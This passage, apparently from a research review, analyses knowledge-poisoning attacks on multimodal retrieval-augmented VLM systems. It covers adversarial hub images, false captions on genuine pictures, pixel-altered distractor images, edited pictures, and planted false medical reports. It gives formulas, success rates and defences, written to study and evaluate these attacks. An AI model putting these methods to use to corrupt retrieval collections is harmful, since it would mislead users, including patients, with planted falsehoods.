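When the reranker had only five entries to choose from, all of them could be planted. That is probably why adding a reranker did not weaken the attack in the earlier table. With fifty, at least 45 entries are genuine, and most of those have several text sections each. A random pick would be a planted entry at most 10% of the time, but the reranker chose one often enough for the attack to succeed 65% of the time.

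A reranker that scores relevance will tend to prefer the planted passage because it is more relevant by that measure. The passage is about fifty words long, and almost all of it answers the question. A genuine encyclopedia section covers many things and may give the completion date in half a sentence in the middle. The flat stretch from fifteen entries onwards may mean that the genuine section that could outrank the planted passage had usually been retrieved by then, so further entries added little.

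Yu and colleagues also varied how many sections the reranker passes on, from one to twenty. The attack's success rate didn't change, because the language model uses only the top-ranked section. This result therefore doesn't show that the attack is robust, and the model never sees a true passage and a false one together in these experiments.

The attack's success rate rose with each planted entry up to five, the number of entries the image search returned, and then levelled off. Each planted entry took fewer than three calls to a VLM and under nine seconds of computation, so an attacker can prepare all five for one question in less than a minute, not counting the effort of getting them into the collection.

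### Side effects on other questions

The retriever in *Spa-VLM* searches by picture alone, so the planted entries come up for every question about that kind of picture. Suppose they fill all five places for photographs of the parish church. When a visitor asks who designed it, the retriever returns five passages stating that it was finished in 1874, and the genuine section about the architect never reaches the reranker. The answer will probably be wrong or missing. That could suit an attacker who wants to cause trouble, but one who wants to change a single date unnoticed would want to avoid complaints about the architect.

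It also limits how many questions about the same thing an attacker can target. To cover the tower's date, architect and height with five entries each, the attacker needs fifteen entries, all with pictures made to match the same photographs. These entries compete for the same five places, so a visitor who asks about the height may get only passages about the date. The attacker could write one passage that covers all three facts, but each claim would then be a smaller part of the text, and the reranker would score the passage lower for each question. A retriever that also compares the question with the stored text would separate the three sets, which in this one respect makes it easier to attack.

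## How one planted entry can be retrieved for many questions

An attacker trying to spread an advertisement or make the system useless, rather than change one date unnoticed, wants a planted entry to be retrieved for as many questions as possible.

An entry's reach is the share of queries for which the retriever returns it. If $s_{(k)}(q)$ is again the $k$-th highest similarity among the honest entries, the reach of a planted entry $p$ over $M$ queries is

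$$\text{reach}(p)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[s(q_i,p)>s_{(k)}(q_i)\big]$$

The copied photograph of the church targets one question. A class attack targets all pictures of one kind of thing, such as a species of bird, and a universal attack targets nearly every question. Reach describes only how widely an entry is retrieved, so an entry can be retrieved for nearly every question and still change few answers.

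### Why some points are close to everything

In a space with many dimensions, a few points are near neighbours of a great many others, including unrelated ones. Researchers call these points hubs and the effect hubness. In an image search, a natural hub might be a bland street scene that is repeatedly retrieved for unrelated questions.

Hubs lie towards the centre of the data, where there are usually almost no other embeddings. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far stored text embeddings were from their common centre and found hardly any close to it. They also found hardly any close to the centre of each cluster of related embeddings.

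Suppose, as a simple model, that each of an embedding's $d$ coordinates varies independently around the centre, following a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. A point's squared distance from the centre then averages $d\sigma^2$ and typically deviates from that average by a fraction $\sqrt{2/d}$. In two dimensions this fraction is 100%, so some points fall close to the centre. In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, it is about 5%, so nearly all points are at about the same distance from the centre and few are close to it. The squared distance between two random points averages $2d\sigma^2$, so an entry at the centre is closer to a typical query than a random entry is, by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

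Cosine similarity gives a similar result. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine between two different queries, and let $\bar v$ be the mean of $n$ query embeddings of length one. Then, on average,

$$\lVert\bar v\rVert^2=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n},\qquad \cos(q_{\text{new}},\bar v)\approx\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}}$$

where $q_{\text{new}}$ is a query that was not among the $n$. As $n$ grows, the second expression approaches $\sqrt\rho$, which is larger than $\rho$ because $\rho$ is less than one. The centre is more similar to new queries than the queries are to each other.

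For example, three people might search a picture collection with text questions whose embeddings are

$$q_1=(0.6,0.8,0,0,0),\quad q_2=(0.6,0,0.8,0,0),\quad q_3=(0.6,0,0,0.8,0)$$

Any two of the three questions have a similarity of 0.36. The genuine picture that answers the first question has the embedding $(0.3,0.4,0,0,0.866)$, so its similarity is 0.50 to $q_1$ and 0.18 to the others. A planted picture with the embedding $h=(1,0,0,0,0)$ has a similarity of 0.60, or $\sqrt{0.36}$, to all three questions. It ranks above the genuine picture for $q_1$, and it also ranks above the genuine pictures for $q_2$ and $q_3$ if their similarity to their own questions is no higher than 0.50.

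The questions share one direction, and each also has its own. A five-dimensional space can fit only a few such questions, but a thousand-dimensional space can fit hundreds, all equally close to $h$.

### Moving a picture to the centre

Ordinary photographs rarely land at the centre, but an attacker can push one towards it. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, were the first to do this across different media. The attacker collects $n$ sample queries, averages their embeddings, and looks for a small alteration $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that solves

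$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\!\Big(f(x+\delta),\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\Big)\quad\text{with every }|\delta_j|\le\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the retriever's image encoder and each $q_i$ has length one. The picture can show anything, such as an advertisement for shoes. The attacker needs the retriever's weights and some representative queries, but doesn't need to know what is in the collection.

The main test used 25,000 captions as queries to search 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. The retriever was ImageBind, a model that embeds pictures, text and sound in one space. A single hub, made from 100 captions with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub among the photographs ranked first for 102. Across a hundred separately made hubs, the average share of captions for which a hub ranked first was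 85.1%, and it fell to 62.8% when changes were limited to 8/255.

This works because a picture near the centre of ImageBind's caption embeddings can match new captions better than their correct photographs typically do. Two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219, so the centre of many captions should have an average similarity of about 0.47 to new ones. The researchers measured 0.454. The altered picture reached 0.392, compared with an average of 0.311 for correct photographs. The same calculation gives 0.40 for a centre computed from 10 sample captions, 0.46 from 100 and 0.47 from an unlimited number, so 100 were enough and more added little.

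However, one hub can take up only one place in the search results. The correct photograph ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it, but the share of captions with it in the top five fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%. Someone who looks only at the first result would see the correct photograph much less often, while a VLM that receives five entries would still get it almost as often as before, along with an irrelevant one. Zhang, Suya and colleagues didn't attach a generator, so their results cover only retrieval.

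For an attacker without the weights, success depended on how closely the substitute models resembled the retriever. With three substitutes, the hub ranked first for 77% of captions on ImageBind, but one substitute used the same visual encoder as ImageBind. On two targets that no substitute resembled so closely, the hub ranked first for at most 0.2% of captions. The choice of sample queries also mattered, as hubs made from video captions ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, compared with 4.8% for hubs made from texts about birds.

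### Pictures that search for pictures

Hubs are much weaker when the query is also a picture. Zhang, Suya and colleagues used 5,724 photographs of birds to search a collection of 200 photographs, one per species. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries. It was in the top ten for 87.7%, but ten photographs are a twentieth of this small collection.

Their explanation is that embeddings cluster by medium. In ImageBind, a random caption and a random picture have a similarity of 0.014, compared with 0.292 for two random pictures. By the square-root rule, a hub among pictures could have an average similarity to them of about 0.54. That would be well above the 0.311 between a typical caption and its photograph, but two photographs of the same bird probably have a similarity above 0.54.

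The researchers also attacked an example image search application published by Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses a version of CLIP that they couldn't inspect, so they optimised the hub on a public version. On the bird photographs, the hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%, compared with about 0.5% and 2.5% by chance. The attack can therefore work on software the attacker didn't build, but the hub missed the top five for most queries. The correct species still ranked first for 24.5% of queries, down from 25.4%.

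Li and colleagues found a similar limit in text-to-text search. They inserted vectors directly into the collection, as an attacker could by publishing a tampered dataset with ready-made embeddings. When the planted vectors made up 1% of the collection and all sat near one global centre, they appeared in about 30% of top-ten lists. Spreading them over the centres of many clusters raised this to as much as 99.85%. But in a collection of hundreds of thousands of vectors, 1% is thousands of planted entries. A single entry seems to be retrieved for nearly every query mainly when the query and the entries are in different media.

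### Hubs for one subject

An attacker may prefer a hub aimed at one subject, because an advertisement that turns up for every query will soon attract attention. To make one, the attacker averages only queries about that subject. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tried two ways of choosing these queries on MS COCO. Hubs built from captions that share a word, such as "car", ranked first for 28.6% of the captions with that word and 0.2% of captions overall. Hubs built from clusters of captions with similar embeddings ranked first for all the captions in their cluster, but also for 8.6% of captions overall.

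The perfect score probably overstates how well the attack works, because the researchers seem to have tested these hubs on the same captions they had averaged to build them. In a stricter test, they built the cluster hubs from other datasets' captions. These hubs ranked first for 72% to 97% of the matching MS COCO captions, depending on the dataset.

Search engineers already have corrections for natural hubs. The one that Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested, querybank normalisation, keeps a bank of typical queries and checks which entries come first for any of them. When such an entry comes first for a new query $q$, the system replaces its similarity with

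$$s'(q,e)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,s(q,e)\big)}{\sum_{b\in B_e}\exp\big(\beta\,s(b,e)\big)}$$

where $B_e$ contains the bank queries most similar to the entry $e$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An entry that is close to many bank queries has a large denominator, so its score drops.

| Hub | First place, no correction | First place, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, all captions | 85.1 | 0.0 |
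| Word-based, its own captions | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| Cluster-based, its own captions | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Cluster-based, all captions | 8.6 | 0.1 |

The correction stops the universal hub but barely affects the narrower ones, since a bank of typical queries contains few about any one subject. It also makes the cluster-based hub harder to notice, because the hub almost stops appearing for captions outside its cluster but keeps most of those inside it. An operator could add more queries about every subject, but the bank might then need millions, and the system has to redo the calculations whenever someone adds an entry. With a faster version that uses part of the bank, the universal hub again reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

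### One entry for a class of pictures

*PoisonedEye*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, attacks a VLM's answers by planting a single image-text pair in the knowledge base. The retriever combines image and text for both queries and entries, so the planted image and its text both affect the entry's ranking. In the class version, the attacker designs the entry to match what many queries of the same kind have in common, so that it can be retrieved across the class.

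This case favours the attacker even though the queries contain pictures. Photographs of one subject resemble each other, so $\rho$ is high and the centre is close to all of them. That probably explains why the retriever returned the planted entry so reliably when *DSPrompt* re-ran the class attack.

An attack still becomes less effective when it targets more questions. In a related attack on 481,782 InfoSeek entries, *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned 77.6% of correct answers wrong when the planted images targeted one query, and 51.6% when they targeted a whole category.

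### From one question to every question

*MM-PoisonRAG* is useful for comparing narrow and universal attacks because it includes both. Its retriever matches text questions against stored images, and hubs are most effective in this setting.

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that the narrow version, local poisoning, produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer up to 56.8% of the time when the attacker had the retriever's weights and 46.4% of the time when the attacker had no access to any model. Access to the weights added about ten percentage points. Most of the attack's success comes from plausible false content about the right subject, which tends to rank well without optimisation.

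The universal version of the attack, global poisoning, makes the system produce irrelevant or nonsensical answers to every question. On WebQA, a single planted entry reduced accuracy to 0%. That result applies only to WebQA and to an attacker who has the weights of the retriever, the reranker and the generator. With those weights, the attacker can optimise one image to rank highly for all questions, stay highly ranked after reranking, and make the generator answer wrongly. The attack was much weaker when Ha and colleagues tested the same kind of entry on a system with a different reranker and generator.

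In another test, the attacker had only the retriever's weights and could plant five entries. Five hubs can push all the genuine evidence out of a short list, so the attacker has less need to know how the generator works.

### Chest X-rays and tissue slides

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents M³Att, an attack on hospital systems in which the attacker needs neither the patient's scan nor the doctor's question. The attacker has a sample of images from the same source as the collection, sorts their embeddings into 40 clusters, and plants one entry per cluster. To make each entry's image, the attacker takes a real medical image near the cluster's centre and changes its pixels by up to 16/255 to move its embedding closer to the centre.

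The false text has to be subtle, since a VLM with medical training may reject an obvious error. The researchers had GPT-5 alter genuine reports by changing the severity of a finding, replacing a disease with a similar-looking one, or changing the recommended follow-up. In a small test, two doctoral students in medicine struggled to pick out the altered reports, even when these made up a tenth of the 200 texts they read.

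The systems search by image alone. The researchers tested three retrievers, CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP, on collections from five datasets, two of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides. The 40 planted entries made up less than 1% of each collection. With CLIP on one set of chest X-rays, a planted entry ranked first for 32.6% of queries, and at least one ranked in the top five for 75.9%.

The effect on answers was much smaller. Across tasks and models, performance fell by an average of 8.78% when the VLM received only the top entry. The table gives results for GPT-5 with SigLIP, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and answering everything correctly scores 100.

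| Task | No retrieval | Clean collection | Poisoned collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (IU-XRay), yes/no | 88.3 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), yes/no | 61.3 | 77.8 | 71.7 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), multiple choice | 74.7 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| Tissue slides (CRC100k) | 45.4 | 95.1 | 85.8 |
| Tissue slides (MHIST) | 31.4 | 67.0 | 55.4 |

In most rows, the poisoned system still does better than GPT-5 without retrieval, because many queries never retrieve a planted entry and a false report doesn't always mislead the model. On yes/no questions about IU-XRay scans, GPT-4o scored 61.5 when it received a planted entry, not far below the 67.4 it scored without retrieval. On CRC100k slides, a planted entry lowered its score from 46.7 to 0. The slides are probably harder for a general model to read, so it depends more on what it retrieves.

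#### Does standardisation help the attacker?

Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy from a few standard angles, so their embeddings lie close together. This makes it harder for one entry to dominate. The centre's advantage over a random entry is $\sqrt\rho-\rho$, which is about 0.25 for the captions in ImageBind. If two random X-rays had a similarity of 0.9, the advantage would be only 0.05, and a genuine scan of a similar patient could easily outrank the planted one. The researchers describe one case in which a planted image went from reaching the top five for 0.01% of queries to reaching it for 5%. That is a large increase, but the hub in MS COCO reached the top five for 98% of captions.

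The same similarity helps an attacker who doesn't have the patient's scan, because one chest X-ray is a reasonable substitute for another. A few dozen clusters cover most of what doctors will submit, and adding more brought little improvement after the common patterns were covered. Standardised images therefore seem to make a single entry weaker, but they also remove much of the need to know the question. An attacker who can plant dozens of entries probably gains overall.

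Two of the assumptions favour the attacker. The sample, the collection and the test scans all come from the same dataset, whereas a real attacker might have to use scans from another hospital's machines. In the version that works without the retriever's weights, the attacker also has to learn how each small change to an image affects its similarity to the cluster's centre. An attacker could get this information from a public embedding service, but not from a hospital assistant that returns only written answers.

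### What one text can claim for many questions

A planted entry that is retrieved for many questions can't realistically carry a separate falsehood for each one, because its text is the same every time. If an attacker wanted it to give false completion dates for 10,000 buildings, at ten tokens per building, the text would need 100,000 tokens, and almost all of it would be irrelevant to any one question.

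A planted entry retrieved for many questions can still carry a message that doesn't depend on the question, such as an advertisement or a link to a fraudulent website, or simply interfere with the model's answer. An instruction is more flexible than a false fact because the model can apply it to any question, but the attack is then prompt injection and no longer depends on the model treating false evidence as true.

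| Attack | Reach | Planted entries | What the attacker knows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye | One class | 1 | Retriever | Chosen answer |
| M³Att | Most scans of one type | 40 | Sample of the collection | Less accurate diagnoses |
| MM-PoisonRAG, global | All questions | 1 | Retriever, reranker and generator | Useless answers |

Shereen and colleagues found the same division in collections of page screenshots. One planted page could spread chosen disinformation for a question or a group of related questions, or it could make the system useless for any question. The second attack failed when the attacker didn't know the models.

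Class attacks are probably the most dangerous, because one falsehood can be relevant to every query in the class. If someone plants an entry that describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, it applies whenever a user photographs that species and asks whether they can eat it. This example works because the whole species is poisonous. Parish churches were completed at different times, so an entry aimed at all of them would have to make a general claim, such as that every church in the county dates from 1874, and a model might well ignore it.

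### Rerankers and larger collections

Reranking should work better against hubs than against the planted passages of Yu and colleagues, which answered one question very directly. A reranker reads the question and the candidate together, and a shoe advertisement at the centre of CLIP's embedding space does not answer the question. To get their single universal entry past a reranker, Ha and colleagues had to optimise it for the reranker as well. Reranking does not help, though, if hubs fill the whole list of candidates.

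The size of the collection also matters little for hubs. If a query's similarities to unrelated entries follow a bell curve, the highest of $N$ similarities is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average. This is 4.13 for 5,000 entries and 5.55 for five million, so a thousand times as many unrelated entries would raise the similarity a hub needs by only about 1.4 standard deviations. Related entries are harder to outrank, and a larger collection usually has more of them. Liang and colleagues, who aimed each planted picture at a particular question, saw retrieval success fall as the collection grew, but it was still between 57% and 88% with 30,000 entries.

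The variety of the collection is probably a bigger obstacle than its size for an attacker who wants to reach every question. Li and colleagues needed a separate centre for each cluster to get from 30% to nearly 100%. A few dozen centres may be enough for an archive of chest X-rays, but an encyclopedia that people search with photographs of churches, birds and aircraft would need many more.

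## Whether the false content sits in the caption, the picture or the page

One part of an entry can get it retrieved while another part misleads the VLM. In the dirty-label entry for the parish church, the copied photograph raised the ranking and the text supplied the false year. That attacker controlled both parts, but many outsiders control only one. They may be able to edit an archive picture's description but not replace the picture, or to upload a picture to a system that writes its own caption. Their influence then depends on what the retriever compares and what the generator receives.

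### A false caption on a genuine picture

Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, study an attacker who can write captions but can't change pictures. They argue that product listings, news archives and scientific image collections often work this way, with curated images and open text fields. Their attack, MM-MEPA, pairs a genuine picture with a false caption. The retriever compares a text question with both parts of each entry:

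$$\text{score}(q,I,t)=\alpha\,e_q\cdot e_{\text{img}}+(1-\alpha)\,e_q\cdot e_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $e_q$, $e_{\text{img}}$ and $e_{\text{meta}}$ are the embeddings of the question, the image and the caption, all of length one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the image. The picture is fixed, so the attacker can only raise the second term. But a caption that follows the question too closely may no longer fit the picture, and an operator who compares the two could notice. The attacker therefore looks for a caption $t$ that solves

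$$\max_t\; e_q\cdot f_{\text{text}}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_{\text{img}}\cdot f_{\text{text}}(t)\ge\tau$$

where $f_{\text{text}}$ is the text encoder and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity between caption and picture that the attacker will accept. In practice, a language model writes several false captions, and the attacker discards those that fit the picture badly and keeps the one closest to the question. Edemacu and Shokri assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's retriever, so the encoder used for this choice would have to be a stand-in.

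The constraint sounds demanding, but it costs the attacker very little. Let $c$ be the similarity between the question and the picture. If $\tau\le c$, the question's own embedding already satisfies the constraint. If $\tau>c$, the highest similarity to the question that any vector can still reach is

$$c\,\tau+\sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-\tau^2)}$$

In CLIP-type spaces, even a matching picture and caption often have a similarity of only about 0.3. With $c=0.25$ and $\tau=0.30$, the formula gives a limit of 0.999. (The practical limit is lower because real sentences can't reach every point in the space and the planted caption must also contain a false answer.) This probably explains why the planted captions fitted their pictures about as well as genuine captions did.

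#### Results by retriever

The tests used 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA. The system retrieved one entry for each MultimodalQA question and two for each WebQA question. The attacker planted one false caption per question. The original entry stayed in the collection, so the system could still retrieve the true caption of the same picture. The table gives percentages with BLIP-2 as the generator. FLAVA and OpenCLIP are image-text models similar in purpose to CLIP.

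| Retriever | Original found, clean | Original found, attacked | Planted entry found | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA: CLIP | 96.5 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 44.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| MultimodalQA: FLAVA | 69.1 | 44.3 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 48.0 |
| MultimodalQA: OpenCLIP | 97.8 | 55.7 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| MultimodalQA: SigLIP | 15.2 | 1.3 | 86.5 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 91.6 |
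| WebQA: CLIP | 66.1 | 52.8 | 89.1 | 36.0 | 5.8 | 64.5 |
| WebQA: FLAVA | 68.4 | 54.1 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 6.1 | 63.9 |
| WebQA: OpenCLIP | 78.5 | 64.8 | 94.1 | 34.5 | 4.5 | 66.7 |
| WebQA: SigLIP | 15.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 25.4 |

The headline figure of 91% comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA, which found the right entry for only 15.2% of that benchmark's questions before any attack. A developer would be unlikely to keep such a system. With the three retrievers that worked properly on this benchmark, the true entry still ranked first more often than the planted one.

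In the last column, Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the model's answer occurs in the planted caption, whether or not the model received that caption. This is why, with CLIP on MultimodalQA, the reported success rate (50.0%) is higher than the rate at which the retriever returned the planted entry (40.4%), which would be impossible for an end-to-end rate. For example, one of their questions is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the answer in the planted caption is stud earrings. A model that never saw this caption and answered only "earrings" would apparently count as misled.

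The retrieval and success rates also seem to have different denominators. On MultimodalQA, all the retrieval rates fit whole numbers of questions out of 230, and 40.4% is 93 questions. Several of the success rates don't fit 230, but all of them fit 202, which would make 50.0% 101 questions. The different denominators don't fully explain the gap, since 93 out of 202 is only 46%. At least 8 of the 101 successes must have happened without the planted caption, and the true number could be much higher. On WebQA with SigLIP, where reported success is more than twice the retrieval rate, roughly half or more of the successes probably happened without it.

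The fall in accuracy is a more reliable measure, and it is still large. On WebQA, accuracy fell by about 30 points with the three retrievers that usually returned the planted entry and by 4 points with the one that rarely did.

The WebQA results also show that BLIP-2 rarely answered correctly even when it received both true and false evidence. With OpenCLIP, the retriever found an original entry for 64.8% of questions and the planted one for 94.1%, so BLIP-2 must have received both for at least 58.9%. It answered only 4.5% of all questions correctly, which is at most 8% of those where it had both. Exact-match scoring is strict, but the same scoring gave 34.5% without the attack. The model probably failed because true captions seldom mention the detail in question. For example, the captions of the other pictures of Susheela don't describe her earrings, so the planted caption is the only text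 that answers the question. The model would have to look at the picture to find out that the caption is false. Newer generators may look at pictures more carefully.

### Altered pictures that push out the evidence

If the operator accepts only pictures and has a model write the captions, MM-MEPA fails because the attacker has no text field to write in. The dirty-label attack fails too, because the model would give the copy of the tourist's photograph an accurate caption. When Ju and colleagues adapted earlier attacks to a system like this, the attacks changed only 2.3% of the correct answers that retrieval had made possible.

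The FAIRP attack doesn't need false content. For a question about a church, the attacker takes unrelated pictures, such as photos of traffic cones, and alters their pixels until the retriever ranks them highly. The system still captions them correctly as traffic cones. If these pictures fill the list of retrieved results, the generator receives three true descriptions of irrelevant things and nothing about the church. The attack has no target answer, so it succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer.

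The accurate caption works against the attacker in a system that fuses image and text. In the church example, the fused query is $(1,1,0)/1.414$. Suppose the altered picture's embedding matches it perfectly, at $(0.707,0.707,0)$, while the caption about traffic cones has the embedding $(0,0,1)$. If the picture counts for a share $w$ of the entry and the caption for the rest, the entry's similarity to the query is

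$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

With equal weights, this score is 0.71, below the genuine entry A (0.76) but above B, the church in the next town (0.53). With $w=0.6$, it rises to 0.83 while A stays at about 0.76, so the traffic cones rank first.

FAIRP allows for this handicap by aiming higher than it needs to. If $b$ is the best score that any entry in the clean collection reaches for the query, the attacker reduces

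$$\max\big(0,\;b+\kappa-\text{sim}(q,f_I(x))\big)$$

where $f_I(x)$ is the embedding of the altered picture alone and $\kappa$ is a safety margin for the caption. Two further terms limit the visible change and penalise any alteration that makes the captioning model less likely to write the original caption. The typical change to a pixel value comes to about 3% of the brightness range.

A picture's embedding can move far while its caption stays the same. To examine this, Ju and colleagues blurred one small square of a picture at a time, in 169 positions, and recorded how much each blur changed the retrieval score and the likelihood of the caption. Across 1,000 pictures, the 34 most important positions for retrieval and the 34 most important for captioning overlapped by 30.9%, compared with about 20% by chance, so the two tasks depend on mostly different parts of the picture. In a harder test,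 one model, BLIP, did both the retrieval and the captioning. Only 1.8% of altered pictures kept exactly the same caption when the attack lacked the term that protects the caption. Adding that term raised the share to 73.2% and lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 54.8% to 52.6%.

#### What a 77.6% success rate measures

The main test had 1,000 InfoSeek questions, three altered pictures for each, and a retriever that returned three entries. The average success rate of 77.6% covers only questions that a model got wrong without retrieval and right with the clean collection, of which there were between 35 and 262, depending on the models. Average accuracy over all the questions was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with the clean collection and 17.2% with the poisoned one. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, which almost exactly cancelled the benefit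 of retrieval.

The attack's success depends on how many genuine entries are retrieved alongside the altered pictures. In a version that used SigLIP to search by image alone, a single altered picture always reached the top three results, but the attack succeeded only 22.8% of the time because two genuine entries usually remained. With three altered pictures, success rose to 95.2%. When the retriever returned only one entry, one altered picture gave success rates between 42% and 81%, depending on the retriever.

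The attacker in these tests had the weights of the retriever's image encoder and of the captioning model. The attack rarely works without the right weights. Pictures made for one retriever reached the top three results on another for only 3% of questions. Unaltered pictures and pictures with random noise never reached the top three.

Altered pictures made for one set of questions worked surprisingly well on another, provided the retriever stayed the same. Ju and colleagues reused the InfoSeek pictures against WebQA's text questions. When the retriever compared these questions with stored images alone, at least one altered picture reached the top three for 85% to 98.5% of questions. The pictures had probably become hubs, because the attacker had pushed them towards queries that were partly text. When captions counted for half of each entry, this share fell to between 1.6% and 13.6%. However,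 giving captions more weight also made the retriever find less of the genuine evidence on InfoSeek.

### An edited detail that answers the question

FAIRP can remove evidence but can't replace it with an answer the attacker chooses. To plant such an answer with a picture alone, the attacker has to make the picture show it. Vis-Poison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, takes a genuine picture that answers the question and changes the relevant detail with image-editing software. In their examples, a sword replaces the book in Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul, and the red downspouts on a pub in Chester become black.

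A general caption usually misses such a change, because the captioning model writes it before anyone has asked a question. Its task is to summarise the picture, and a summary of a photograph of a rooster will mention the bird and perhaps the farmyard. When Liang and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for a caption of one such photograph, its attention spread over the whole scene. When they asked how many toes a rooster has, its attention moved to the feet. If the captioner $C$ describes the edited picture $I^p$ and the original $I^c$ in the same words, then

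$$\text{sim}\big(E(q),E(C(I^p))\big)=\text{sim}\big(E(q),E(C(I^c))\big)$$

where $E$ is the text encoder. The edit has no effect on the ranking, but it can decide the answer once the generator receives the picture and the question together. A system that embeds pictures directly behaves similarly, since most of the picture is unchanged. In a sample of 180 pairs, the original and edited versions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in 88.3% of cases when the system compared captions, and in 98.9% when it compared images.

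The method works only for facts a picture can show. Of the 1,000 InfoSeek questions in the FAIRP tests, Ju and colleagues classed 801 as non-visual, such as who made an artwork or when a building went up. An attacker could give the parish church a second tower or change the numerals on a date stone above the door. But if the photograph shows no date stone, the attacker has no natural detail to edit to show the date 1874.

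#### Success at 30,000 entries

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 cases, spread evenly over nine kinds of edit. Half were questions that two test models could both answer without a picture, and half were questions that neither could. Some systems searched machine-written captions, and others compared the question directly with stored images. Each returned one picture and passed only that to the generator. With 30,000 entries in the collection, the end-to-end success rate ranged from 40.16% to 65.40% across six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

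These rates count only the edited pictures that a verifying model, Gemma 4-31B, judged to support the false answer, which were 4,416 of 6,046 (73%). In a smaller test of 180 edits, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer for 73.9% of the 134 that passed this check and for 60.0% of all 180. Leaving out the failed edits is reasonable if the attacker can inspect edits before using them and try again, or doesn't mind which question to corrupt. For an attack on one particular question, 60.0% is closer to the chance of success on the first try. Gemma 4-31B also chose the false answers, planned the edits and judged the generators' replies. Its judgements of the replies agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but its checks of the edited pictures agreed less well (0.73).

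A more serious doubt is whether the edited pictures had to compete with the originals. The questions and original pictures come from WebQA, but the researchers added the edited pictures to collections of everyday photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, and they don't describe adding the originals as well. For the question about the pub in Chester, the edited picture may therefore have been the only picture of that pub among 30,000 photographs of other things, in which case a good retriever should rank it first.

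Better components helped the attacker, which fits this reading. With 30,000 COCO pictures, the edited picture ranked first for 57.2% of questions when Llama 4 Scout wrote the captions and for 79.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. In systems that compared questions with images directly, it ranked first for 66.8% of questions with an old CLIP model and 84.1% with a recent Qwen retriever.

If the genuine picture had been in the collection, the retriever would have had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. If it chose the edited one half the time, the end-to-end rate would drop to roughly 20% to 33%, though this is a guess. A system that returns two pictures would pose a different problem, since the generator would receive both versions. Liang and colleagues tried returning three pictures, which lowered generation success from 70.6% to 63.1%, but the collection was again COCO, so the extra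 pictures were probably irrelevant. The set-up may still be realistic for an obscure subject, such as a small parish church, which might well have no genuine picture in the collection.

Once the picture had reached the generator, the kind of edit made a large difference. Changing a colour produced the false answer 86.9% of the time and replacing an object did so 83.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% for changing the number of objects and 53.9% for rearranging the layout. VLMs often miscount objects and misjudge their positions, so some of the count and layout attacks probably failed because the model didn't detect the altered detail.

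#### Overriding what the model already knows

A model may give a poisoned answer because it has learned nothing about the subject and relies on the only evidence it has. To separate this from cases where the evidence overrides what the model has learned, Liang and colleagues first asked each question without a picture. The six models answered 49.3% correctly on average. When then shown the edited picture for those questions, they switched to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time.

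The corresponding rate for questions they had got wrong follows from the overall figure. Let $a$ be the share answered correctly without a picture, $o$ the override rate, $w$ the success rate on the remaining questions, and $g$ the success rate on all of them. Then

$$g=a\,o+(1-a)\,w$$

With $g=69.8\%$, $w$ is about 77%. Knowing the answer therefore lowered the attack's success by about 15 points, which is limited protection.

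Some of the answers counted as knowledge may have been lucky guesses, since some questions have only two plausible answers, such as whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars. Guesses should be more common among the hard questions, which the models answered correctly only 20.6% of the time, and the override rate was indeed higher there (69.1%) than on the easy questions (60.6%). The rate for easy questions is probably the fairer estimate, because a correct answer to one is better evidence of knowledge.

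The instructions also matter, because the researchers told the models to answer based on the retrieved image. A model that reports a sword in Rembrandt's hand is doing what the developer asked, and it might have mentioned the book if the instructions had asked it to point out conflicts. The result therefore doesn't show that the models failed to notice the contradiction, but it is still relevant to the many real systems that tell the generator to rely on retrieved evidence.

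### One planted page

In a collection of page screenshots, the picture and the text are the same pixels, so whoever adds a page controls everything the retriever and the generator receive from it. Shereen and colleagues tested the effect of planting a single page in two small collections, one with 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence, the other with 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports and 52 questions. The retriever normally returned one page, so the planted page had to outrank the genuine pages in the collection.

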